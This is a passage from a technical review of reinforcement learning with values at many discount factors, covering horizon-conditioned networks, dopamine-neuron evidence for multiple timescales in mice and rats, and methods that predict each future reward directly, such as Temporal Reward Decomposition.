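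### Horizon-conditioned models in 2026

In the largest recent test of a network that takes the discount as an input, the network predicts future states instead of values. Farebrother and colleagues give it 1−γ and the logarithm of the horizon as well as γ, because they found that the extra inputs made its output more sensitive to the discount. To get a value, they average the reward over the predicted states and multiply by the effective horizon, which is 200 steps at γ = 0.995. At that discount, an error of 0.01 in the average reward becomes an error of 2 in the value.

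The penalty that makes predictions at different horizons agree cut the error by up to 28% in the giant maze at γ = 0.995, but by only 4% to 5% in the medium one. The highest discount in training was 0.996, so this test lies just inside the trained range. The algorithm draws γ uniformly from 0 to that maximum, so only about 0.6% of draws have horizons above 100 steps. That may explain some of the difficulty at long horizons, given what Sherstan and colleagues found about drawing from the γ scale.

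Farebrother and colleagues also show samples at γ = 0.998, a horizon of 500 steps, when the longest horizon in training was 250. At γ = 0.99, the networks with and without the penalty do about equally well. At 0.998, the network without the penalty puts states through walls and misses the far end of the route, while the network with it stays much closer to the truth. The researchers attribute the failure to errors that build up over long horizons, but querying the network above its trained maximum could also have contributed. These samples come from one maze task and don't measure how far one can extrapolate.

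Long horizons are hard to learn even inside the trained range, because less of each training target comes from observed data and more comes from the network's own estimates. At γ = 0.99, only 1% of the target is observed. The recorded jumps that Lawson and colleagues use would raise that share to about 11% if the jumps were at a discount of 0.9.

Chung and colleagues use a model that takes a number of steps as input instead of a discount. Their agent succeeded in 55% of standard tasks and 22% of long ones, compared with 48% and 16% for the same agent with a model tied to a single discount. These success rates are weak evidence about distant horizons, because with their settings the predictions reached only about 5 steps ahead on average in the standard tasks and 10 in the long ones. They also found that predictions for large numbers of steps were inaccurate early in training.

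### Checks that need no true values

An observer can test a network's values without replaying the agent's future a thousand times. If rewards are never negative, the value must rise with γ and curve upwards. A stricter test applies the formula for the delay of a single reward to neighbouring pairs of discounts. The delay must never be negative, and it must never fall as the discounts rise, because higher discounts give more weight to later rewards. The rewards of 1 after 2 steps and 2.32 after 10 pass this test, with delays of 3.2 and then 6.7. If a network's values gave delays of 6 and then 4, at least one of the values would be wrong. Neither test applies when losses are possible, because a later loss can correctly make the value fall as γ rises.

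The TD error provides a test that works even when rewards include losses. The observer lets the agent take new steps under the same policy and computes the error at the queried discount. The error should average zero in every state, not just across all states, because overestimates in some states can cancel underestimates in others. Small errors accumulate over the horizon, so an average error of 0.01 at every step makes the value at γ = 0.99 wrong by 1. The test can't detect that the network has missed a distant reward if the new steps never reach it.

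The series also gives a way to check the slope of the value curve, which can be wrong between the training discounts even if the network fits the values at those discounts. The second term of the series is γ′ − γ times the slope at γ, so the slope should equal the expected weighted sum of the values at later states, where the next state has weight 1 and each state after it has γ times the weight of the one before. For room A at γ = 0.5, the slope and the sum are both 10.

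The most direct check is to leave some discounts out of training and compare the network's output there with that of a separate learner trained at those discounts. Leaving out a few in the middle of the range tests interpolation, while testing extrapolation requires leaving out every discount whose horizon is longer than some cutoff. Success at twice the longest trained horizon is weak evidence of success at ten times that horizon.

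### Why a smooth curve can still give the wrong profile

Suppose an agent expects a reward of 1 at the next step and 2 at the step after, so its true value curve is γ + 2γ². A network has learned the curve 0.225 + 0.3γ + 2.5γ² instead:

| γ | True value | Network's value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.6 | 1.320 | 1.305 |
| 0.7 | 1.680 | 1.660 |
| 0.8 | 2.080 | 2.065 |
| 0.9 | 2.520 | 2.520 |

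The network is never more than 1.3% off in this range, so it would pass most tests on held-out discounts. No check of the curve's shape can reject it, because its curve is exactly the value curve of another possible future, with rewards of 0.225, 0.3 and 2.5. Inversion returns those rewards, which include an immediate reward the agent doesn't expect and, at the next step, less than a third of the reward it does expect.

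The TD error could reveal the mistake, but only with a lot of data. If the next state's values are right, the TD error at γ = 0.7 averages 0.02. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the observer needs about 2,500 visits to this one state to measure the average to within 0.01.

Querying the network at more discounts doesn't help. Averaging over a larger bank reduces errors only when they are independent, and a smooth network's errors at discounts of 0.70 and 0.71 are nearly the same. Five hundred queries would all fall on the same wrong curve, and the decoder would recover the wrong profile with higher confidence.

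A query at γ = 0 would settle this case, provided the network had trained there. The value at γ = 0 is the expected immediate reward, which the observer can check by watching, so the network's 0.225 would stand out against the true value of 0. No such check exists for late rewards. If a reward of 1 is certain to come at step 20, its value at any discount differs by at most 0.007 from that of the same reward equally likely to come at any step from 15 to 25. A network's values must be more accurate than that to show whether the agent expects the reward at a definite time.

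## Do dopamine neurons carry values at many discounts?

Dopamine neurons fire more than usual when an animal meets an unexpected reward or a cue that predicts reward, at their usual rate when a fully expected reward arrives, and less than usual when an expected reward does not come. A TD error is positive, zero and negative in the same three cases. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, note that researchers have replicated this match across tasks, species and recording methods.

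A TD error can reveal a value. Suppose a mouse can't tell when the next trial will begin, so it expects little reward in the next few seconds. Then it smells an odour that has always preceded a reward of size R by t seconds. The value jumps from about zero to Rγᵗ, so the TD error is also about Rγᵗ. If each dopamine neuron computes its error with its own discount factor, the responses of many neurons to one odour approximate the values at many discount factors.

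### Four odours and four delays

After testing the readout on simulated tracks, Masset and colleagues looked in mice for a set of dopamine neurons that carry values at many discount factors. Four odours predicted a drop of water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 and 9.375 seconds respectively, each delay 2.5 times the one before. The team recorded 78 identified dopamine neurons in eight mice and analysed 50 of them.

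They fitted a curve to each neuron's responses to the four odours. Exponential curves fitted better than hyperbolic ones, and the discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a spread of 0.21 between neurons. A neuron at 0.56 loses 44% of its response for each second of delay. This is what exponential discounting predicts for a neuron at the average and for neurons one spread below and above it, as a share of the response to an immediate reward:

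| Discount per second | Horizon, 1/(−ln γ) | 0.6 s | 1.5 s | 3.75 s | 9.375 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.0 s | 53% | 21% | 2% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.56 | 1.7 s | 71% | 42% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 0.77 | 3.8 s | 85% | 68% | 38% | 9% |

The neurons differ most at the middle delays. At the longest delay, 9.375 seconds, nearly all of them should be silent, so an observer can learn about that delay only from the few cells with high discount factors.

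Masset told Harvard's Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology that researchers used to take this variability for noise. Some of it must be noise, because four noisy responses give only a rough estimate of a neuron's discount, and the estimates would scatter even if every neuron had the same one. The spread of 0.21 therefore can't establish on its own that the neurons differ. Masset and colleagues also measured the same neurons a second time, which can establish it.

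### Decoding the delay

They ran the regularized inversion with the fitted discounts on the responses to each odour, which gave a probability distribution over the delay of the reward. As a control, they repeated the analysis with a model in which all neurons share one discount. The decoder with many discounts came closer to the true delay than the control for three of the odours, but not for the one that predicted water after 0.6 seconds.

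The mathematics of the control suggests why. If every neuron has the same discount, every row of the matrix is the same, and the regularized inversion can return only one shape, a profile proportional to γᵗ. The responses affect its height, and rescaling the profile to add up to 1 removes even that. So a single-discount model gives the same answer for all four odours. At a discount of 0.56 per second, the answer is a distribution that starts at its highest point and has a mean of 1.7 seconds. On average, it misses the true delay by these amounts:

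| True delay | Average miss of a single-discount answer |
|---|---|
| 0.6 s | 1.3 s |
| 1.5 s | 1.2 s |
| 3.75 s | 2.4 s |
| 9.375 s | 7.7 s |

A decoder can beat this at 9.375 seconds if its output shows only that the reward is late. At the two short delays there is much less room for improvement, and the decoder's own blur may cancel any gain.

The task is also easier than reading an unknown profile, because the mice expected a single drop and two accurate values are enough to locate a single reward. An observer would need values accurate to about 0.001 to separate two drops at 1.5 and 3.75 seconds without further assumptions, and recordings of single neurons are unlikely to be that accurate.

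A more serious objection is that the argument may be circular. Masset and colleagues estimated the discounts from the same four delays that the decoder had to recover. If a neuron's responses follow γᵗ closely, a decoder given the fitted γ will nearly always return a sensible t. Masset and colleagues answer this objection by decoding with discounts estimated from a different task. Another good test would be to add an odour with a fifth delay and leave it out of the fitting, because the decoder would then have to place it between the delays used in the fitting.

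### Ramps in virtual reality

In the other task, each mouse approached a reward through a virtual-reality scene while Masset and colleagues recorded 90 neurons. Dopamine often climbs gradually during such an approach, a pattern called a ramp. Dudhabhate and Costa date its discovery to 2013 and note that the standard TD account doesn't predict it when the animal fully expects the reward. In that case, the discount in the TD error cancels the growth in value during the approach.

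They stop cancelling if the neurons share one value signal but apply different discounts to it. Suppose that the shared value V grows by a factor of 1/g at each step. A neuron with discount γᵢ then has the error

δᵢ = γᵢ V(next) − V(now) = (γᵢ/g − 1) V(now)

With g = 0.9, a reward of 1 gives a shared value of 0.35 ten steps away and 0.9 one step away. Between those two points, the error of a neuron with a discount of 0.95 rises from 0.02 to 0.05, and that of a neuron with a discount of 0.8 falls from −0.04 to −0.10. The error of a neuron with a discount of exactly 0.9 stays flat. The direction and steepness of a neuron's ramp therefore indicate how its discount compares with g. Masset and colleagues estimated each neuron's discount in this way by fitting a model with a shared value function.

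Across the 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, a neuron's discount in the odour task correlated with its discount in virtual reality at 0.45. With so few neurons, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.66, and at 0.45 one estimate accounts for only a fifth of the variation in the other. But noise in both estimates lowers the correlation, so the true agreement is probably stronger. This correlation is the best evidence that a discount is a property of the neuron, because one estimate comes from brief responses to odours and the other from slow changes during an approach.

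But a bank could not be read from the neurons' responses if the neurons also shared a single value at the cue. Each neuron would multiply the same number by its own γᵢ only once, so the ratio between two neurons' responses would be nearly the same for all four odours. The odour responses actually fall at different rates in different neurons, which requires values that are at least partly separate. Fully separate values would not explain the ramps, though, because each neuron's errors would average zero once learning was complete.

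A model of both tasks therefore needs some sharing, but not too much. In Masset and colleagues' simulations, the timing could still be read when sharing was slight, but not when it was complete. Researchers have yet to find a single amount of sharing that reproduces both the ramps and the odour responses.

*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) suggests that a neuron's discount might come from the shape of a circuit's response. The paper traces TD-like errors to this circuit, which runs from the striatum, a deep brain region that receives much of the dopamine, back to the dopamine neurons. In the TD equation, a brief pulse of value V produces a rise of γV and, one step later, a dip of V, so the size of the rise relative to the dip is the discount γ. Two neurons with differently shaped responses would therefore apply different discounts to the same incoming value,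 as the ramp model assumes.

### One mouse or eight?

Masset and colleagues pooled the 50 neurons from eight mice, about six per mouse. The wide range of discounts could therefore come from differences between mice, with all the neurons in any one mouse having much the same discount. The discounts would still agree across tasks, because a patient mouse would be patient in both, but no single mouse would have a bank of values at many discounts.

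Thirsty mice lick at the spout before the water comes. If the discounts reflected each animal's patience or thirst, they should correlate with this anticipatory licking, but Masset and colleagues found that they did not. This counts against the idea that the discounts vary because the mice differ, although licking measures patience only loosely. It also means that the licking data don't link a neuron's discount to the mouse's behavior.

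To settle the matter, researchers would need to test whether neurons from the same mouse have different discounts and whether those discounts stay the same across the two tasks. With six neurons per mouse, the answer would be rough. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) published the curated recordings and analysis code in *Data and code for 'Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain'*, so other researchers can run this test. They can also check how much the results depend on the choice of 50 neurons out of 78, which matters because a brain region that read the bank would receive signals from the other 28 too.

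### Exponential or hyperbolic cells?

In 2008 Shunsuke Kobayashi and Wolfram Schultz had reached a different conclusion about single neurons. They showed monkeys pictures that predicted juice after delays of 2 to 16 seconds. The neurons responded less to pictures that predicted longer delays, and a hyperbola fit the decline better than an exponential. *Updating dopamine reward signals* reports that the monkeys also discounted hyperbolically when choosing between early and late rewards. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* puts the loss of value at about 25% after 4 seconds, 50% after 8 and 75% after 16.

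Masset and colleagues argue that a population of neurons, each discounting exponentially with its own discount factor, can produce non-exponential behaviour such as hyperbolic choices, much as Kurth-Nelson and Redish's small learners did. But averaging over a population doesn't explain hyperbolic discounting in a single neuron, unless that neuron already receives a mixture of values at several discount factors.

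The exponential and hyperbolic curves are also hard to tell apart. An exponential that halves every 8 seconds loses 29%, 50% and 75% of its value at 4, 8 and 16 seconds, and a hyperbola through the same midpoint loses 33%, 50% and 67%. Dopamine neurons respond to the physical salience of a stimulus as well as to its value, according to the same 2010 review. If every cue evoked a constant tenth of the full response, whatever the delay, the response of a neuron that discounts exponentially would level off at long delays, as a hyperbola does. Which curve fits better can therefore depend on whether the fit includes a constant term.

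The species may also differ. The monkeys' rewards lost half their value in 8 seconds, while the average mouse neuron lost half its response in 1.2 seconds. Masset and colleagues' longest delay was about eight times the mouse half-life, while the monkeys' longest delay was about twice theirs. The mouse experiment therefore covered more of the discount curve's tail, where an exponential and a hyperbola differ most.

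For the readout, the diversity of the curves matters more than their exact shape. If neuron i responded in proportion to 1/(1 + kᵢt), with a different kᵢ for each neuron, an observer could replace γᵢᵗ with these weights in the matrix and invert it as before. But the inversion would separate delays considerably less well. Epstein and Schotland's analysis, applied to hyperbolic weights, implies that they square the factor by which the transform shrinks fine detail. With errors of 0.001, delays would have to differ by a factor of 4.6 to be told apart, compared with 2.4 for exponential weights.

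Fiorillo, Newsome and Schultz (2008), in *The temporal precision of reward prediction in dopamine neurons*, found that the dopamine prediction error became less precise as the delay between cue and reward grew. This is compatible with a bank of values at many discounts, since inverting one also blurs late rewards, but almost any biological clock would blur them too.

### A map of time and size

An ordinary bank can't separate a reward's size from its probability. Sousa (2024) proposed in a doctoral thesis that the dopamine system avoids this limit. The thesis introduces time-magnitude reinforcement learning, a model that learns the joint distribution of reward times and sizes. Its learners differ in how steeply they discount and how they respond to rewards of different sizes. Tano and colleagues' Laplace code has the same two dimensions, discounts and reward thresholds. Sousa adds an efficient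 code that adapts to the environment. In general, such a code devotes most of its resolution to the outcomes an animal encounters, so a mouse that usually gets small drops of water could tell small drops apart precisely and large ones only roughly.

Sousa and colleagues tested the model in a 2025 *Nature* paper. They trained mice on cues that predicted water at different delays and in different amounts, and recorded from dopamine neurons identified with light. The neurons varied in how steeply they discounted delay and in their tuning to reward size. From the first 450 milliseconds of the population's response to a cue, the researchers could compute a two-dimensional map of the likely time and size of a reward. The Champalimaud Foundation (2025), where the team works, traces the project to a talk Sousa heard about six years earlier by Matthew Botvinick of Google DeepMind, who helped propose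 that dopamine neurons encode a distribution of returns.

The short window matters because, in the first 450 milliseconds after the cue, the animal can rely only on what it has learned about the cue. A neuron that fired when the water arrived, or tracked the passage of time, would also carry information about the delay, but only later.

The cues in such an experiment lead to one delivery of water per trial, so the probabilities of each combination of time and size fully describe the mouse's future reward. If a trial had several rewards, the map would not show how they depend on one another. The Laplace code without memory has the same limitation.

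Sousa and colleagues also found that the reward times they decoded from the neurons correlated with the mice's anticipatory behaviour. This goes further than the licking analysis by Masset and colleagues, but the two results don't conflict, because that analysis used each neuron's discount rather than the delay decoded from all of them. How much the correlation adds depends on whether it also holds among trials with the same cue. A mouse that has learned four cues will lick at four different times, and the decoder will give four different delays, so the two would correlate across cues even if the mouse timed its licks with an unrelated part of its brain. A correlation among trials with the same cue would be much harder to explain that way.

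The researchers used a simulated foraging task to show why the whole map might be useful to an animal. If the animal becomes hungry and now prefers a small meal at once to a large one later, it can use the map to revalue its options without learning again.

The two teams worked separately and reached the same main conclusion, that identified dopamine neurons in mice discount delayed rewards at different rates. For now, this agreement is the closest thing to a replication of either study.

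### Horizons across the striatum

Dopamine neurons send their output to different parts of the striatum, and the time horizon may depend on which part receives it. In *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024) measured dopamine release in rats with a fluorescent sensor and optical fibres. They compared the dorsolateral striatum, which is important for quick movements, with the dorsomedial and ventral striatum, which help organise behaviour over longer periods.

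In the most direct test, five rats heard tones signaling that a sugar pellet might arrive after 0.6, 3 or 12 seconds. All three regions responded more to the tones for shorter delays. The response to the tone for the 0.6-second delay was slightly smaller than the response to an unpredicted pellet in the ventral striatum, and much smaller in the dorsolateral striatum. Discounting was fastest in the dorsolateral striatum and slowest in the ventral striatum, whether the fitted curves were exponential or hyperbolic. Each fit used three adjustable numbers to match four average responses, so the experiment is better evidence for the order of the regions than for either curve.

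Mohebi and colleagues found the same order when they looked at past rewards. In a task where the chance of reward kept shifting, the response to a reward was smaller when the rat had recently earned a lot. The span of past rewards that best explained this effect was shortest for the dorsolateral striatum and longest for the ventral striatum. TD learning doesn't require the past and future horizons to match, because the step size and the discount factor are separate settings. Mohebi and colleagues suggest that predicting further ahead may require samples from further back.

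Different horizons also explain an odd result from another of their experiments. Tones signalled a 75%, 25% or 0% chance of a pellet about three seconds later. After training, dopamine responses in the dorsomedial striatum differed clearly between the tones. The dorsolateral striatum barely responded to any of them. The ventral striatum responded positively to all three, even the one that never led to a pellet, and its responses were slow to differ between tones.

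Mohebi and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a network whose three parts had time constants of 2, 10 and 1,000 seconds. The timing of the trials shows why it works. Trials started about 26 seconds apart, and half of all trials brought a pellet:

| Time constant | Value added by the 75% tone | Value of later trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.16 | almost 0 |
| 10 s | 0.55 | less than 0.1 |
| 1,000 s | 0.75 | about 19 |

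The tone doesn't change the value with the shortest horizon much, because the pellet is too far away. It changes the value with the longest horizon by only about 4%, and a learner needs many trials to detect such a small difference. This is a practical limit on any biological bank, since a value with a very long horizon includes rewards from many later trials and can take a long time to learn well enough that it reliably reflects the current trial.

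With regional differences, loops through different parts of the striatum could keep a bank's values separate. But Mohebi and colleagues note that the loops also converge, and they don't address how the brain chooses between predictions with different horizons. They used fibres to measure the combined dopamine release from many nerve endings, so their results can't show how much neurons within one region differ.

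The direction of the gradient is disputed. In 2004 Saori Tanaka and colleagues scanned people who were choosing between immediate and future rewards, and found nearly the reverse. Activity in the lower front part of the striatum tracked immediate rewards, and activity in its upper rear part tracked future ones. Mohebi and colleagues acknowledge that some imaging studies point to fast discounting in the ventral striatum, but cite a large literature in which the ventral striatum helps animals resist impulsive choices and work for delayed rewards. Brain scans measure blood flow, which reflects much besides dopamine, so the two methods may be measuring different things.

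The regions might also have the same discount factor and still seem to discount at different rates. Mohebi and colleagues offer one possible explanation, which is that activity in the dorsolateral striatum changes faster. If every change of state reduces value by the same fraction, a region that passes through five states per second will discount faster than one that passes through one. At γ = 0.9 per state, a reward one second away keeps 59% of its value in the first region and 90% in the second.

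Kato and Morita (2025), in *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, propose another. In their model, learned values fade, and fade faster in some parts of the striatum than in others. In the simplest case, each visit to a state adds αδ to its value, where δ is the TD error, and forgetting removes dV. The value settles when the two are equal, so δ = (d/α)V. The error never disappears, and it ramps up as the value rises towards the reward. With no reward along the way, δ is also γV(s′) − V(s), which gives

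V(s) = [ γ / (1 + d/α) ] · V(s′)

The bracket behaves like a smaller discount factor. If γ is 0.99 and forgetting is a tenth as strong as learning, the bracket is 0.9, and a horizon of 100 steps looks like a horizon of 10. Forgetting can therefore produce both ramps and apparent differences in discount factor.

Neither explanation makes it much harder to work out when an animal expects reward. The inversion requires the rate at which each signal falls with delay, whether a discount, quick changes of state or forgetting causes the fall. The explanations do lead to different predictions about what happens when circumstances change. If forgetting is responsible, for instance, longer breaks between training sessions should make a neuron appear to discount delayed reward more steeply.

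### Accounts that reject the TD error

All of this assumes that dopamine signals TD errors, which Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) dispute in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. In their account, animals learn by looking back from important events, such as rewards, to judge whether a cue preceded them more often than chance would explain, rather than by correcting predictions of the future. They propose that dopamine marks events that have, or may have, a meaningful cause or effect. Their model is called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), and its output often resembles a TD error.

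ANCCR relies on a memory of recent events that fades with time. If the memory fades exponentially, as it does in Shankar and Howard's model, the weight of a cue that came t seconds before the reward declines as γᵗ. Neurons with memories of different lengths could then show the exponential decline that Masset and colleagues measured, and the decoder would still recover the delay. But that delay would be how long before rewards the cue usually came, and the neurons would not hold discounted sums of future reward.

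Ramps offer one way to test the accounts. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, found ramps in mice only when the gap between trials was short relative to the trial. ANCCR can produce this pattern if the memory lasts less time when rewards are more frequent. The finding also complicates the virtual-reality estimates, which are based on the assumption that a ramp's shape reflects a fixed discount in the neuron. If a longer gap flattens the ramp, the estimated discount for the same neuron would change. Recording the same neurons with short and long gaps would show how far the estimates depend on the schedule.

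*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, published in February 2026, reports that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart, in direct proportion to the gap. If the gap is ten times as long, mice learn ten times as much from each pairing of cue and reward, so they learn the same total amount in an hour. An ordinary TD learner with a fixed step size learns more from more pairings. The finding challenges that model, but it need not affect the readout, because a step size that changes for all neurons together cancels when an observer compares them.

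Another dispute concerns how the link between a cue and its reward weakens. Qian and colleagues weakened this link in mice by giving them extra rewards. It weakened more when the extra rewards came without warning than when another cue announced them, and Qian and colleagues took this as evidence that animals predict forwards. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, from January 2026, argues that the mice may have treated the two cues as alike. If so, every reward still followed some cue, which would protect the original link under ANCCR as well, and the experiment can't separate the two accounts.

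In a May 2026 review, Dudhabhate and Costa regard many of the mismatches as repairable. Several groups have proposed that different dopamine neurons represent different values or states in parallel, and values at many discounts would be one example. Other findings look harder to reconcile with TD errors, such as dopamine's contribution to learning when no reward is present, which an error about reward alone can't explain. The review cites neither Masset and colleagues' recordings nor those of Sousa's team, and its objections concern the TD error itself, not the diversity of discounts. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, from October 2026, also treats how closely dopamine matches TD errors as unsettled, because dopamine neurons are so varied.

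A value is a sum, so a neuron's response to a cue that predicts two rewards should equal the sum of its responses to cues that predict each reward alone. *Updating dopamine reward signals* reports that dopamine responses followed the discounted sum of all the rewards ahead as monkeys worked through a series of steps with several possible rewards. That supports the idea for dopamine neurons in general, but in a bank of values at many discounts it has to hold in each neuron at that neuron's own discount, so testing it neuron by neuron would be especially useful. If an odour predicted one drop of water after 1.5 seconds and another after 3.75, a neuron with a discount factor of 0.35 per second should respond with 23% of its response to an immediate drop, a neuron at 0.56 with 53%, and a neuron at 0.77 with 105%.

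## Is it better to predict each future reward directly?

An agent's values at many discount factors encode the timing of rewards indirectly, so an observer has to invert them to recover the timing. There may be no alternative with an animal, but the builder of an artificial agent can choose what its network learns. Towers and colleagues train a network to output the expected reward at each future step, a method they call Temporal Reward Decomposition (TRD).

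An ordinary value network of this kind has one output per action, the value of taking that action now. TRD replaces each of these outputs with N + 1 outputs. The first N are the expected discounted rewards at steps 0 to N − 1, and the last is the expected discounted sum of all later rewards. They add up to the ordinary value, so the agent can choose actions as before.

In the drone example, the path to the coins and the path to the treasure chest have nearly equal values. With γ = 0.95 and N = 4, their outputs are very different:

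| Path | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 and later | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down, to the coins | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up, to the chest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

The chest falls in the remainder, so its size and delay stay mixed, as in any single value. One more output would separate them.

### Learning the parts

The reward an agent expects two steps from now is the reward it will expect one step ahead when it reaches the next state. Each output can therefore learn from its neighbour. If yᵢ is the output for step i, z is the remainder and s′ is the next state, the targets are

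y₀: r

yᵢ: γ yᵢ₋₁(s′), for i from 1 to N − 1

z: γ [ y_{N−1}(s′) + z(s′) ]

In the corridor, with N = 2 and γ = 0.9, the outputs are (10, 0, 0) for room C and (0, 9, 0) for room B. Room A's first output is 2, its second is 0.9 × 0 = 0, and its third is 0.9 × (9 + 0) = 8.1. These add up to the usual value of 10.1.

The targets also add up to the ordinary TD target, but TRD computes a separate error for each output instead of training the network only on the sum. Towers and colleagues tried training on the sum and found that the outputs did not converge to the correct individual values. The outputs (2, 0, 8.1) and (5, 5, 0.1) have the same sum, so they produce the same error when only the sum is compared with the target. All the targets use the same next action, the one with the highest total value, so the outputs describe a single policy.

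Each output can cover a group of w steps to reach further ahead. With w = 2 and N = 2, the coins become (0.95, 1.76, 0.81) and the chest becomes (0, 0, 3.26). Predicting 30 steps takes 30 outputs at w = 1, or 6 at w = 5, plus the remainder. The training data must then include w rewards in a row. If these come from old recordings, some may follow actions that the agent would no longer take.

### Three retrained Atari agents

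Towers and colleagues tested TRD on Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman. For each game they took an existing agent as a teacher and trained a TRD network for 1 million steps on recorded experience and 4 million in the game. An extra term in the loss pulled the new agent's choices towards the teacher's. With N = 25 and w = 1, one training run per game gave these scores:

| Game | Original agent | TRD agent |
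|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,433 | 2,756 |

The gains of 3% to 13% could be chance or the effect of more training. The researchers also varied N and w separately, and then together with N × w fixed at 24, repeating each setting three times. Every setting came close to the teacher's score. Larger N did not visibly hurt performance, so they used N = 40 for their explanations. Training ran about 10% slower, at 248 steps per second instead of 274, partly because the teacher's network also had to run.

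They also checked that the outputs added up to nearly the same values as the teacher's. This is weak evidence about the individual outputs, since many different sets of outputs have the same sum. They don't report comparing each output with the reward the agent went on to collect at that step, which would be a stronger test.

TRD's most direct explanation is a plot of the next 40 expected rewards. In a Space Invaders example, the agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps, with sharp peaks at steps 6 and 15. The third expected reward was spread over steps 23 and 24, and the fourth over steps 30 to 40. Training clips rewards to between −1 and 1, so in these games an expected reward of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a reward. Knowing the size of every reward would also let readers separate size from probability when using a bank of values at many discount factors.

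TRD can also produce a saliency map for each future reward. In one Breakout scene, the ball mattered most for the reward at the next step and the bricks mattered more for the reward 40 steps ahead. In a scene near the end of a game, the pattern for the ball reversed, and Towers and colleagues could not explain why.

The remaining kind of explanation compares two actions. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the difference in expected reward between firing and waiting spiked in one direction, then in the other, and then was almost zero, because firing brought much the same reward slightly sooner.

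People without technical training may struggle with such plots, so *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) added summaries written by a language model. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested a plot and summary on 100 people, who had to work out which of four goals a Ms. Pacman agent was pursuing. They were right 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 53.0% for people shown a video of the agent's behaviour in a similar situation. They did best when the agent's goal was to lose a life (50.5%), the only goal with negative rewards, and averaged about 30% on the other three. Participants also rated this explanation the hardest to understand. People would have the same difficulty with a profile inverted from a bank, however accurate it was.

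### Subtracting fixed horizons

An older method gets the same profile by subtraction. De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, learn a separate value Vʰ for each horizon h, which counts the next h rewards and nothing after them:

Vʰ(s) ← Vʰ(s) + α [ r + γ Vʰ⁻¹(s′) − Vʰ(s) ], with V⁰ = 0

At γ = 1, room A has values 2, 2 and 12 for horizons 1, 2 and 3. Subtracting the previous value from each one, starting from 0, gives the reward profile 2, 0 and 10.

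If we subtract the update for one horizon from the update for the next, r cancels and the TRD rule remains. In a table with equal step sizes and starting guesses of zero, the two methods therefore learn identical profiles. After three walks down the corridor with α = 0.5, both give (1.75, 0, 1.25), the same profile that inverting a bank gave at that point. So direct prediction doesn't learn about distant rewards any faster. Its advantage is that it avoids the magnification of errors caused by inversion.

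Learning values for fixed horizons is also more stable. Ordinary TD learning updates a value partly from its own estimate, and with a network and data from a different policy, this feedback can make the value grow without limit. With fixed horizons, each value's update uses only the estimate for a shorter horizon. De Asis and colleagues tested this on Baird's counterexample, a seven-state task designed to make ordinary TD learning fail. In 1,000 runs, the values for a horizon of 100 swung widely at first but consistently settled. Neither a bank nor TRD's remainder has this protection.

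De Asis and colleagues also trained a deep agent with 64 horizons on Lunar Lander. It improved more steadily than a standard deep agent, which suggests that dozens of extra outputs needn't hurt learning. But each horizon in this agent assumes the best actions for that horizon, so the differences between successive horizons may not be the rewards of any one policy. At the fork where the left branch gives 10 and the right gives 0, 50 and −50, the best totals over one, two and three steps are 10, 50 and 10. Their differences are 10, 40 and −40, and neither branch gives those rewards. In random grid worlds, De Asis and colleagues found that disagreements over the best action occurred mostly at short horizons. To read out the expected rewards correctly, all the horizons must evaluate the same policy, as in a bank.

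### A separate predictor for a finished agent

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) predicts each future reward directly. The method leaves a trained agent unchanged and learns fixed-horizon values for its policy in a separate table. The learner can use data from exploratory behaviour, as long as it can query the agent for its action in each next state. It can therefore also predict what would follow an action that the agent rejected.

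Their test used a simulated taxi with limited fuel, in which one move in ten fails because of traffic. They predicted the probability of events such as pick-up, refuelling and running out of fuel at each of the next 30 steps. In one position with 10 units of fuel, the taxi would most likely pick up its passenger at step 4 or 5 and finish at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it would refuel first and pick up the passenger at step 18 or later.

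Unlike the TRD study, this one compared the predictions with exact answers. The mean squared errors were below 0.0006, so a typical error in a probability was at most about 0.024. But the largest error for each event ranged from 0.12 to 0.28 for actions the agent chose and from 0.21 to 0.78 for the others. Ruggeri and colleagues call the explanations reliable, which is fair on average, but a single profile can be badly wrong. Most errors were underestimates, because the values started at zero and each horizon's underestimate carried over to the next. Each predictor also used 5 million training steps, while the agent needed only 500,000.

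### The two routes over 100 steps

Suppose rewards of at most 1 can come at any of the next 100 steps and the agent's discount is 0.99. About eight discounts are as many as a bank can use if its values have errors of 0.001. The alternatives compare as follows:

| | Bank of 8 values | TRD with N = 100 | Fixed horizons 1 to 100, at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs per action | 8 | 101 | 100 |
| Effect of errors of 0.001 in the outputs | Blurs delays closer than a factor of 2.4 | Shifts an expected reward by at most 0.0027 | Shifts an expected reward by at most 0.002 |
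| Rewards after the last step | Can distort the whole profile | Go into the remainder | Ignored |
| Training needed | None if the agent already has the bank | Retraining, as published | A separate predictor |

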